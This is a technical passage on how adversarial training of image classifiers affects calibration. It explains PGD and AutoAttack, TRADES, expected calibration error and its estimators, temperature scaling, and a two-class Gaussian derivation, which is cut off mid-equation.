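# Calibration of adversarially trained neural networks on clean and adversarial inputs during training

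## Adversarial training and the confidence of a classifier

Adversarial training is a method for making a classifier, usually an image classifier, harder to fool. At every training step, an algorithm slightly alters the training images to raise the classifier's loss as much as possible, and the classifier then learns from the altered images. Researchers mostly judge the result by its accuracy on ordinary and attacked images. But a classifier also assigns a probability to each prediction, and accuracy doesn't measure whether those probabilities are reliable. If a network is well calibrated, about 80% of the predictions to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 are correct. The calibration of an adversarially trained network may differ between ordinary and attacked images, and it may depend on when training stops.

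A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level of confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct.

### Logits, softmax and confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit, which can take any value. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

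$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

Suppose a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and frog, gives an image logits of 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 23.80. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the prediction is "cat" with confidence 0.844. Adding the same number to all three logits would change nothing, since the confidence depends only on the differences between them. Multiplying them all by a positive number other than 1 changes the confidence but not the prediction. Doubling them to 6, 2 and 0 raises the confidence to 0.980, and halving them to 1.5, 0.5 and 0 lowers it to 0.629. Two networks can therefore make the same prediction on every image, and so have the same accuracy, but differ widely in confidence.

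The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true class. In the example, the loss is 0.17 if the image shows a cat and 2.17 if it shows a dog. The loss keeps falling as the probability of the true class rises towards 1, even after the prediction is correct. As Guo and colleagues point out, a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can therefore lower its loss further just by becoming more confident.

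### Adversarial examples and the perturbation radius

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used an optimisation routine to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network misclassify it, and they found a hard-to-see change for every network and image they tried. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, these changes reduced accuracy to 0%, whereas accuracy was still 51% under random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable. The drop in accuracy evidently depends much more on the direction of the change than on its size.

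Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* of why tiny changes to an input can change a network's output. A linear unit multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. If every input value moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The total change therefore grows with the number of values, even when $\epsilon$ is tiny. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with $\epsilon = 8/255$ the sum moves by about 96 times the average weight. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

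To compare attacks, researchers fix a norm for measuring perturbations and a perturbation radius ε, the largest perturbation allowed in that norm. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is its largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, adopted radii established in earlier papers. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the radii for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes, are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, the ℓ∞ radius is 4/255.

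The ℓ∞ limit allows each of the 3,072 values to change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels. If every value changes by 8 levels, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, well above the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. A perturbation at the ℓ2 limit changes each value by only about 2.3 levels if it is spread evenly, but it can instead change a single value by half its range. Both radii are meant to be small enough to leave the true class unchanged. A clean input is an unmodified test image, an adversarial input is the same image after an attack, and robust accuracy is accuracy on adversarial inputs.

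### The min-max objective

Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained networks on an equal mix of clean and adversarial inputs. The version that became standard is due to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote the goal as a single problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

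Here θ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its true class, δ for the perturbation and $L$ for the loss. The inner maximisation is an attack that finds the permitted perturbation with the highest loss, with the weights held fixed. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the average of this worst loss over the data. In practice, for each batch of images, the algorithm runs an attack against the current weights, computes the loss on the attacked images, and takes one gradient step on the weights.

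This alternation is not obviously sound, because the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Mądry and colleagues justified it with Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient computed at an exact inner maximum is a valid descent direction for the whole problem. Real networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, because their loss has kinks and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. The better evidence is that the adversarial loss fell steadily in their training runs.

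The adversarial training objective uses the clean image only as the centre of the region that the attack searches. It has no term for the probability that the network assigns to the clean image, so the network's confidence there is a by-product of what it learns on the perturbed images around it.

### PGD and other attacks

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the usual way to carry out the inner maximisation. In the ℓ∞ norm one step is

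$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only this direction, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount α. The projection Π then moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest edge of that range.

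Suppose a pixel has a value of 100 on the 0–255 scale, and PGD uses a radius of 8 and a step size of 2. The value can then range from 92 to 108. PGD starts from a random point in that range, say 105. If the gradient is positive, the first step raises the value to 107. If it is positive again, the second step raises the value to 109, and the projection cuts it back to 108. All the other values move at the same time, and the algorithm computes a new gradient before each step. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with seven such steps. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2023) used ten, with the same step size and radius.

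The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues is a single-step version of PGD. It computes the gradient once, at the clean image, and moves every value by the full ε. This takes little compute, but the gradient at the clean image can be a poor predictor of the loss eight levels away. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM inputs at this radius, the networks fitted those particular inputs and had no resistance to PGD.

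*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that uses only the network's output scores. The ℓ∞ version begins by adding vertical stripes to the image. It then repeatedly picks a random square patch, shifts each colour channel within the patch to one end of its permitted range, and keeps the change if it reduces the margin, the score of the true class minus the largest other score. The patches shrink as the search continues. Because the attack needs no gradients, it still works on networks whose gradients are useless to PGD.

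*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines Square attack, two variants of PGD that reduce their step size when progress stalls, and FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. One PGD variant increases the cross-entropy, and the other increases a ratio of logit differences that stays the same when all logits are multiplied by a constant. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published defences without random components. For all but one, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded ten percentage points. AutoAttack is still commonly used to measure robustness. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it widely accepted and draws on 98 CIFAR-10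 models that RobustBench has evaluated with it at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 shows how much the choice of attack matters.

| Attack (ℓ∞, ε = 8/255) | How it searches | Accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean inputs) | – | 87.3% | Mądry and colleagues |
| FGSM | One gradient step | 56.1% | Mądry and colleagues |
| PGD | 7 gradient steps | 50.0% | Mądry and colleagues |
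| PGD | 20 gradient steps | 45.8% | Mądry and colleagues |
| Square attack | Random search, up to 5,000 queries | 53.1% | Croce and Hein |
| AutoAttack | Worst case over four attacks | 44.0% | Croce and Hein |

The version that Croce and Hein tested had a clean accuracy of 87.1%, so the rows are only nearly comparable. Every robust accuracy in the table is an upper bound, since an attack can miss a harmful perturbation that exists. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports a run of the same basic method that does better against PGD, with 85.1% accuracy on clean inputs and 54.7% under 20-step PGD. That run used WideResNet-34-10, a large network common in this literature.

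Accuracy depends only on whether an attack changes the prediction, but confidence also depends on how far the attack continues afterwards. PGD keeps raising the loss after the prediction becomes wrong, and may end with a high probability on the wrong class. Square attack stops at the first misclassified input. FAB returns points on or very near the boundary between two classes, where the top two probabilities are almost equal. Confidence figures for adversarial inputs therefore mean little without knowing which attack was used.

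### The TRADES loss

The main alternative to the min-max objective is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Its loss has one term for the clean input and another for the difference that an attack makes:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = \mathrm{CE}(p(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} D\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

CE is cross-entropy, $p(x)$ and $p(x')$ are the softmax outputs on the clean and the perturbed image, and β is a weight. $D$ measures how far apart the two outputs are, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_k p_k(x)\log\frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(x')}$, which is zero when they are identical. The true class appears only in the first term, so mislabelling an image would not change the second.

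The second term of the TRADES loss penalises a change in confidence even when the attack fails to change the prediction. In the cat example, suppose the clean logits are 3, 1 and 0 and an attack halves them. The confidence falls from 0.844 to 0.629, but the prediction is still "cat". The divergence between the clean and adversarial probabilities is 0.117, so with β = 6 the second term adds 0.70 to the loss, about four times the 0.17 from the cross-entropy term. Unlike the min-max objective, TRADES also trains the clean probabilities directly.

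The inner maximisation again uses PGD, but Zhang and colleagues start the attack a tiny random distance from the clean image. At the image itself, the divergence and its gradient are both zero, so the attack would have no direction to move in. The weight β (written as 1/λ in their paper) sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a fairly small network, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. Their main experiments used weights of 1 and 6, and Wu and colleagues also used 6.

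### Epochs, learning-rate drops and checkpoints

An epoch is one pass through the training set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so with batches of 128 an epoch has 391 weight updates, each preceded by an attack on the whole batch. These attacks make adversarial training typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training, by Zhang and colleagues' estimate.

The learning rate sets how far the weights move in each update. Many training runs hold it constant for a long stretch and then cut it, often by a factor of ten. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, cut it at epochs 100 and 150. The adversarial training loss that Mądry and colleagues plotted for CIFAR-10 falls sharply at each cut in the learning rate. A network can change a good deal within a few epochs of a cut, so a measurement taken just before it may be a poor guide to the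 network just after.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Papers commonly report the final checkpoint, from the last epoch, and the best checkpoint, which has the highest robust accuracy on held-out data. Wu and colleagues measure this accuracy under 10-step PGD. The two checkpoints can differ considerably because of robust overfitting, in which test robust accuracy falls late in training while training robust accuracy keeps rising. Because the best checkpoint is chosen by robust accuracy alone, confidence and accuracy may agree more closely at another epoch.

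## How expected calibration error is defined and estimated

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. Write $\hat p$ for the confidence of a prediction. In symbols, a calibrated classifier satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{correct} \mid \hat p = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

and the population ECE is the average distance between the two sides of this equation:

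$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big|\,\mathbb{P}(\text{correct} \mid \hat p) - \hat p\,\big|\Big]$$

A finite test set does not allow anyone to compute this average directly, because confidence is continuous. The test set may contain a single prediction with confidence 0.8137, and the accuracy of one prediction is either 0 or 1. Guo and colleagues therefore used an estimate that Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht had proposed in 2015. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ bins of equal width, sorts the predictions into them by confidence, and compares accuracy with confidence in each bin:

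$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the fraction of those that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their mean confidence. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins, which became the most common choice.

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions at three levels of confidence, each in its own bin.

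| Predictions | Confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 45 | 0.90 | +0.05 | 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 24 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 8 | 0.40 | +0.15 | 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.030 |
| 100 | 0.81 (mean) | 77 | 0.77 | +0.04 | 0.070 |

The ECE is 0.07, so confidence misses accuracy by seven percentage points on average.

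In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) criticised ECE for using only the predicted class's probability and for pooling classes that may err in different directions. One of their ImageNet networks had an ECE of 0.067, but a calibration error of 0.224 when they computed it class by class.

A low ECE also doesn't make a classifier useful. If ten classes are equally common and a classifier gives each a probability of 0.1 on every image, its accuracy and confidence are both 0.1 and its ECE is zero. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, gave this as the reason to expect a lower ECE at larger training radii, and found this on corrupted images. Measures that also penalise inaccuracy are a useful check, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021)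 reports two of them alongside ECE. These are the cross-entropy and the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome.

### The direction of the error

The absolute value removes the sign of each gap. Suppose a second classifier has the same three confidence levels but makes 50, 21 and 14 correct predictions. Its accuracies are 1.00, 0.70 and 0.70, so each gap has the same size as before but the opposite sign. The ECE is again 0.07, although this classifier is underconfident overall and the first is overconfident. The sign matters for adversarially trained networks because a drop in confidence can either correct overconfidence or create underconfidence.

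The simplest remedy is to report the signed gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. It is 0.81 − 0.77 = +0.04 for the classifier in the table and 0.81 − 0.85 = −0.04 for its mirror image. But overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel in the signed gap. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by splitting the calibration error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part. For the classifier in the table, the parts are 0.055 and 0.015. Their sum is the ECE, and their difference is the signed gap.

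A reliability diagram gives the most detail, plotting each bin's accuracy against its confidence, so the points of a calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The table would give a point slightly below the diagonal at 0.95, one slightly above it at 0.75, and one far below it at 0.55. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin contains, so a large gap may come from only a few images. Guo and colleagues placed a histogram of the confidences above each of their introductory diagrams, which shows how the predictions are distributed. On CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, they compared LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet. LeNet's bars lay close to the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.049 at 55% accuracy. The ResNet reached 72% accuracy, but its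 bars lay well below the diagonal and its ECE was 0.165.

Some of this literature defines "overconfidence" differently. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel, 2019) defines it as the mean confidence on wrong predictions, and "underconfidence" as the mean of one minus the confidence on correct predictions. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) adopts these definitions. Under them, a perfectly calibrated classifier can be heavily overconfident. If all its predictions have confidence 0.8 and 80% of them are correct, its overconfidence is 0.8, because the wrong predictions also have confidence 0.8. A network can therefore become less overconfident in this sense just by lowering its confidence everywhere, even if that doesn't bring confidence closer to accuracy.

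### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it, while the predicted classes, and therefore accuracy, stay the same.

To choose T, Guo and colleagues hold the weights of the trained network fixed and minimise the cross-entropy on validation images that the network has not trained on. This is a convex problem in the single variable 1/T, and solving it takes a fraction of a second. At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives the condition

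$$\sum_i z_i^{(y_i)} = \sum_i \sum_k q_i^{(k)} z_i^{(k)}$$

where $z_i^{(k)}$ is the logit of class $k$ on image $i$, $y_i$ is the true class and $q_i^{(k)}$ is the probability after scaling. On the left is the total of the true-class logits. On the right is the total that one would expect if the scaled probabilities were correct. An overconfident network puts too much probability on its largest logits, which makes the right side too large at T = 1. Raising T moves probability to the smaller logits until the two sides agree.

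The fitted temperature therefore shows whether the network is overconfident (T > 1) or underconfident (T < 1). With two classes whose logits differ by $d$, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-d/T})$. Suppose every prediction has confidence 0.9 before scaling, so $d = \ln 9 = 2.20$, but only 80% are correct. The cross-entropy is lowest when the confidence is 0.8, which requires $d/T = \ln 4 = 1.39$ and so T = 1.58. If the original confidence were 0.7 with the same accuracy, the fitted temperature would be 0.61.

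A single temperature cannot correct overconfidence in some groups and underconfidence in others. If the classifier in the table has two classes, its fitted temperature is about 1.23. The three confidences fall from 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 to about 0.92, 0.71 and 0.54. This almost closes the gap in the most confident group but widens it in the middle group, which was already underconfident. The ECE falls only from 0.070 to 0.063, even though the mean confidence is now within 0.01 of the accuracy.

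Temperature scaling works very well on ordinary networks, which mostly err in one direction. Guo and colleagues used it to reduce the ECE of a CIFAR-100 ResNet from 0.165 to 0.013, and that of a CIFAR-10 ResNet from 0.046 to 0.008. They also tracked the best temperature over an ordinary CIFAR-100 training run and found that it rose throughout, as the network became more confident. Wenger and colleagues found that the ECE of a small network trained on handwritten digits began to rise after 20 epochs, while its test error was still falling. Calibration and accuracy can therefore be best at different epochs even without attacks.

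The fitted temperature also depends on the fitting criterion and the data. Nixon and colleagues found that the temperature with the lowest cross-entropy is not the one with the lowest calibration error. Kireev and colleagues used a fine grid search to find the temperature that minimised ECE on clean test images, then measured ECE on CIFAR-10 images with artificial noise, blur and similar corruptions. For an ordinary network, this temperature reduced ECE on the corrupted images from 0.166 to 0.113. Most of the error remained, so a temperature that suits clean images can be a poor fit for images from another distribution, and there is little reason to expect adversarial inputs to be easier.

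### Bounds from accuracy and mean confidence

Papers often report accuracy and mean confidence along with ECE, and the three numbers constrain each other. Let $a$ be the accuracy, $c$ the mean confidence, and $w_m = |B_m|/n$ the fraction of predictions in bin $m$. The signed gap is the weighted sum of the gaps in the bins, and the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values:

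$$|c - a| = \Big|\sum_m w_m\big(\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\big)\Big| \le \sum_m w_m\big|\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\big| = \mathrm{ECE}$$

The two are equal when no bins have gaps of opposite sign. For an upper bound, take any two numbers $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1. Their distance is the difference between $1-u$ and $1-v$, and since neither of these is negative, it is at most their sum. Setting $u = \mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ and $v = \mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ and averaging over the bins gives

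$$|c-a| \;\le\; \mathrm{ECE} \;\le\; 2 - a - c$$

For the classifier in the table, this places the ECE between 0.04 and 0.42, and the actual value is 0.07. The range is much narrower when accuracy and confidence are both high. A network with an accuracy of 0.95 and a mean confidence of 0.97 must have an ECE between 0.02 and 0.08, so a reported ECE of 0.3 would have to be a mistake or a different quantity. The bounds cast doubt on some published figures for released CIFAR-10 models. Both bounds hold for any choice of bins and for the population ECE, as long as the accuracy, mean confidence and ECE come from the same predictions.

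Wenger and colleagues published the lower bound in a less recognisable form. In their notation, $o$ is the mean confidence on wrong predictions and $u$ is the mean of one minus the confidence on correct ones, and their theorem is

$$\big|\,o\,\mathbb{P}(\text{wrong}) - u\,\mathbb{P}(\text{correct})\,\big| \le \mathrm{ECE}$$

The term $o\,\mathbb{P}(\text{wrong})$ is the part of the mean confidence that comes from wrong predictions. The term $u\,\mathbb{P}(\text{correct})$ is the accuracy minus the part of the mean confidence that comes from correct predictions. Subtracting the second term from the first gives $c - a$. In the table's example, the terms are 0.1585 and 0.1185, and their difference is again 0.04.

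### Bins, bias and sample size

Binning can hide error. If the groups at 0.95 and 0.75 in the table shared a bin, that bin would have a mean confidence of 0.875 and an accuracy of 0.8625. The opposite gaps would nearly cancel, and the ECE would drop from 0.07 to 0.04 without any change in the classifier. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that with unlimited data the binned error never exceeds the true one. They also showed how bad the shortfall can be: for any set of bins, there is a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. In an experiment on ImageNet, they recalibrated a network and measured its error on 25,000 images. With 15 bins the error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins revealed at least twice as much. (They squared the gaps before averaging, and report the same pattern for ECE.)

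Finer bins contain fewer predictions each, so their measured accuracies are noisier. Because ECE uses the absolute difference between accuracy and confidence, this noise appears as miscalibration. In a perfectly calibrated bin with confidence $p$ and $k$ predictions, the expected absolute difference is roughly $0.8\sqrt{p(1-p)/k}$. If 10,000 predictions are spread evenly over 15 bins, with a typical confidence near 0.8, the ECE will be about 0.012 even with perfect calibration. With 1,000 predictions, it will be about 0.039.

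The noise is larger for intermediate confidences than for extreme ones, since $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is 0.49 at a confidence of 0.6 but only 0.10 at 0.99. Noise alone therefore tends to raise the measured ECE more for a network that adversarial training has made less confident than for an ordinary network tested on the same number of images. On CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images, a difference of around 0.01 between two such networks is weak evidence that their calibration differs.

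Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured these effects by simulation. They fitted smooth curves to the outputs of real networks to create realistic artificial data with a known true error. The standard estimate was too high for perfectly calibrated models, and the bias grew as the true error shrank. In a separate test with evenly spread confidences, reliably detecting a true error of 0.02 took more than 10,000 samples. With fewer than 500 samples, the error had to exceed 0.10 to be detected reliably. These thresholds, too, are for squared gaps, so they are only a rough guide for ECE.

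Using more bins hides less calibration error but makes the estimate noisier. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives a bound on the total bias that is smallest when the number of bins grows with the cube root of the sample size, provided that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence. For 10,000 samples, the cube root is about 22, the same order of magnitude as the customary 15 bins. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) points out that without some assumption of this kind, no estimator of this type of error is guaranteed to approach the true value as data accumulate.

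The placement of the bins matters as well. Equal-width bins suit ordinary CIFAR-10 networks badly, because nearly all predictions land in the top bin and the others are almost empty. Equal-mass bins adapt their edges so that each contains the same number of predictions. Nixon and colleagues used them in their adaptive calibration error, which also covers every class:

$$\mathrm{ACE} = \frac{1}{KR}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\big|\mathrm{acc}(r,k) - \mathrm{conf}(r,k)\big|$$

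where $K$ is the number of classes and $R$ is the number of equal-mass bins per class. An ACE value is not comparable with an ECE value, since most of the probabilities it averages over are close to zero. Equal-mass bins also work for the ordinary top-class ECE, and Roelofs and colleagues found that they consistently gave less bias than equal-width bins. The advantage was smaller on ImageNet, where confidences are more spread out. It may be small for adversarially trained networks for the same reason.

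Roelofs and colleagues recommended two corrections to use with equal-mass bins. One estimates the noise in each bin and subtracts it, and it had the lower bias for perfectly calibrated models. The other, the sweep estimator, keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next, and it did better on realistic, miscalibrated models. The sweep relies on the assumption that more confident predictions are more often correct. This is reasonable on clean images, but an attack can break it by making wrong predictions the most confident.

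### Kernel and smoothed alternatives

Because bins have sharp edges, a tiny change in confidence can greatly change the ECE. Suppose 100 predictions have confidence 0.8 and 80 are correct, so that the ECE is zero. If the confidence of the correct predictions rises to 0.801 and that of the wrong ones falls to 0.799, the ECE with 14 equal-width bins is 0.0006. With 15 bins, an edge at exactly 0.8 separates the correct predictions from the wrong ones, and the ECE jumps to 0.319. The population ECE jumps in the same way, so the flaw is in the definition as well as in the bins.

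The distance to calibration avoids the jump. It is the smallest average change to the predictions that would make the classifier calibrated, which is about 0.001 here. Test data alone don't determine this distance, but a related quantity, the smooth calibration error, is possible to estimate:

$$\mathrm{smCE} = \sup_{w}\;\mathbb{E}\big[w(\hat p)\,(Y - \hat p)\big]$$

$Y$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The weight function $w$ takes values between −1 and 1, and its slope may not exceed 1, so it cannot treat 0.799 and 0.801 very differently. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) notes that the same formula gives the ECE if the limit on the slope is removed. Błasiok and colleagues proved in 2023 that the distance to calibration lies between smCE and $4\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{smCE}}$, a result that *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth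 Calibration Error* (2025) builds on. An smCE of 0.01 is therefore compatible with a distance anywhere from 0.01 to 0.57.

Kernel calibration error uses a different family of weight functions, for which the maximum has a closed form. Its square is the average of $(Y_i - \hat p_i)(Y_j - \hat p_j)\,k(\hat p_i, \hat p_j)$ over pairs of predictions, where the kernel $k$ is large when two confidences are close together. If predictions with similar confidence tend to err in the same direction, the products are mostly positive and the error is high. The result has its own scale and isn't an estimate of ECE. Other kernel methods estimate ECE by averaging accuracy over nearby confidences instead of within bins. They require choosing a kernel width instead of a number of bins, and the kernel method that Roelofs and colleagues tested had by far the largest bias on realistic data. When a kernel method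 covers the full vector of class probabilities, the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of classes, as Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) note in *h-calibration*.

Berta and colleagues made the most recent comparison of estimators and introduced one that needs neither bins nor a kernel. A model fitted on one part of the data predicts whether accuracy at each confidence is higher or lower than that confidence. The estimator then averages the gaps on the remaining data, counting a gap as positive if it goes in the predicted direction and negative otherwise. Wrong predictions can only lower the expected estimate, so it tends to be too low, whereas binned estimates tend to be too high. Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators on two-class problems with a known true error. Most of those that fit and evaluate on the same data overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of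 trials, compared with 13% to 34% for variants of the new method.

Top-class ECE treats each prediction as simply right or wrong, so the two-class results are the relevant ones. In those results, the plain estimate with 15 equal-mass bins was statistically tied with the new default method. The test problems used tabular data and classifiers with small errors, so the ranking may differ for robust image classifiers. Equal-mass bins still seem a sound default, and a large ECE from the older equal-width estimate is unlikely to be an artefact if the test set has 10,000 images.

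### Calibration error on adversarial inputs

Clean ECE is computed on the same test images for every classifier. An attack such as PGD uses the true label and the gradients of the network under test, so it perturbs the test set differently for each network. The adversarial ECEs of two networks are therefore computed on different images, even if the attack settings are identical. A single network's adversarial ECE also depends on the attack's radius, number of steps and stopping rule, because changing any of these changes the inputs.

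An attack's stopping rule can have a large effect on expected calibration error, and PGD and Square attack use different rules. Suppose an attack on a two-class classifier leaves 50 of 100 predictions correct with confidence 0.7 and flips the other 50. The final confidence of the flipped predictions depends on where the attack stops.

| Confidence of the 50 wrong predictions | Robust accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
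|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (attack stops at the boundary) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 (attack continues) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Robust accuracy is the same in all three cases, but the ECE varies by a factor of three. It is lowest when wrong and correct predictions have the same confidence, because both then fall in the same bin and partly offset each other. In that case, however, confidence does not distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones. When the attack stops at the boundary, a confidence threshold of 0.6 would separate them perfectly, but the ECE is twice as high.

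When a network's accuracy is zero, its ECE is just its mean confidence $c$, because the gap in each bin equals the bin's confidence. Ordinary networks often have zero accuracy under PGD. If such a network has a mean confidence of 0.99, its ECE is 0.99. A high temperature could lower that to nearly 0.1, the lowest possible confidence with ten classes, without correcting any predictions. Comparing the network's ECE with that of a robust network that is right on half the images would mostly reflect the difference in accuracy.

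Grabinski and colleagues warn that ECE is hard to interpret when accuracy is below 50%, since a network can be less confident in its few correct predictions than in its many wrong ones and still have a low ECE. For example, suppose 30 of 100 predictions are correct with confidence 0.28 and the other 70 are wrong with confidence 0.33. With 15 equal-width bins, all 100 fall in the same bin, so the ECE is the difference between the mean confidence of 0.315 and the accuracy of 0.30, which is 0.015. The same thing can happen at higher accuracies, so the 50% threshold is best treated as a rule of thumb. The warning matters in practice because robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ radius are often close to 50%.

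An adversarial ECE is therefore most informative when reported with the robust accuracy and mean confidence under the same attack, because readers can use these to work out the signed gap between confidence and accuracy, and the bounds. The ECE under PGD is also not a worst case, since PGD searches for a high loss, while other attacks search directly for a high calibration error.

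## A two-class example: why adversarial training lowers confidence on clean inputs

A classifier with one input value and one weight has an exact solution, which explains why adversarial training lowers confidence on clean inputs. The example is only an illustration, because image networks differ from it in ways that also affect calibration.

Two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, are equally common. The input x is a single number with a normal distribution, whose mean is μ for class +1 and −μ for class −1, and whose standard deviation is σ for both. The classifier has one positive weight w and gives class +1 the probability

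$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-wx}}$$

so $wx$ is the logit of class +1 minus the logit of class −1. The classifier predicts +1 if x is positive and −1 if x is negative, with confidence $1/(1+e^{-w|x|})$. The weight affects only the confidence, so clean accuracy is Φ(μ/σ) for every positive w, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, studied this set-up with μ = σ = 1, where the accuracy is 84.13%, the highest that any classifier can reach.

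### The optimal weight with and without an attack

Bayes' rule gives the true probability of class +1 at each clean input:

$$P(y=+1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\mu x/\sigma^2}}$$

Average cross-entropy is lowest when the classifier outputs exactly this probability, so standard training with unlimited data leads to $w = 2\mu/\sigma^2$.

Now suppose an attack can change x by up to ε, with ε smaller than μ. The loss on one input is $\log(1+e^{-wyx})$, which rises as $yx$ falls, so the worst perturbation moves x by the full ε towards the other class, to $x - \epsilon y$. This holds for every input and every positive weight. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that FGSM finds this worst perturbation exactly for logistic regression.

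The adversarial inputs again have two normal distributions, but with means ±(μ − ε). The problem has the same form as before with μ − ε in place of μ, so adversarial training leads to

$$w = \frac{2(\mu-\epsilon)}{\sigma^2}$$

The derivative of the loss confirms this. Write $v = yx - \epsilon$, and let $g$ be its density. The derivative of the average loss is zero when the average of $v/(1+e^{wv})$ is zero. At the weight above, $e^{-wv} = g(-v)/g(v)$, and the average becomes

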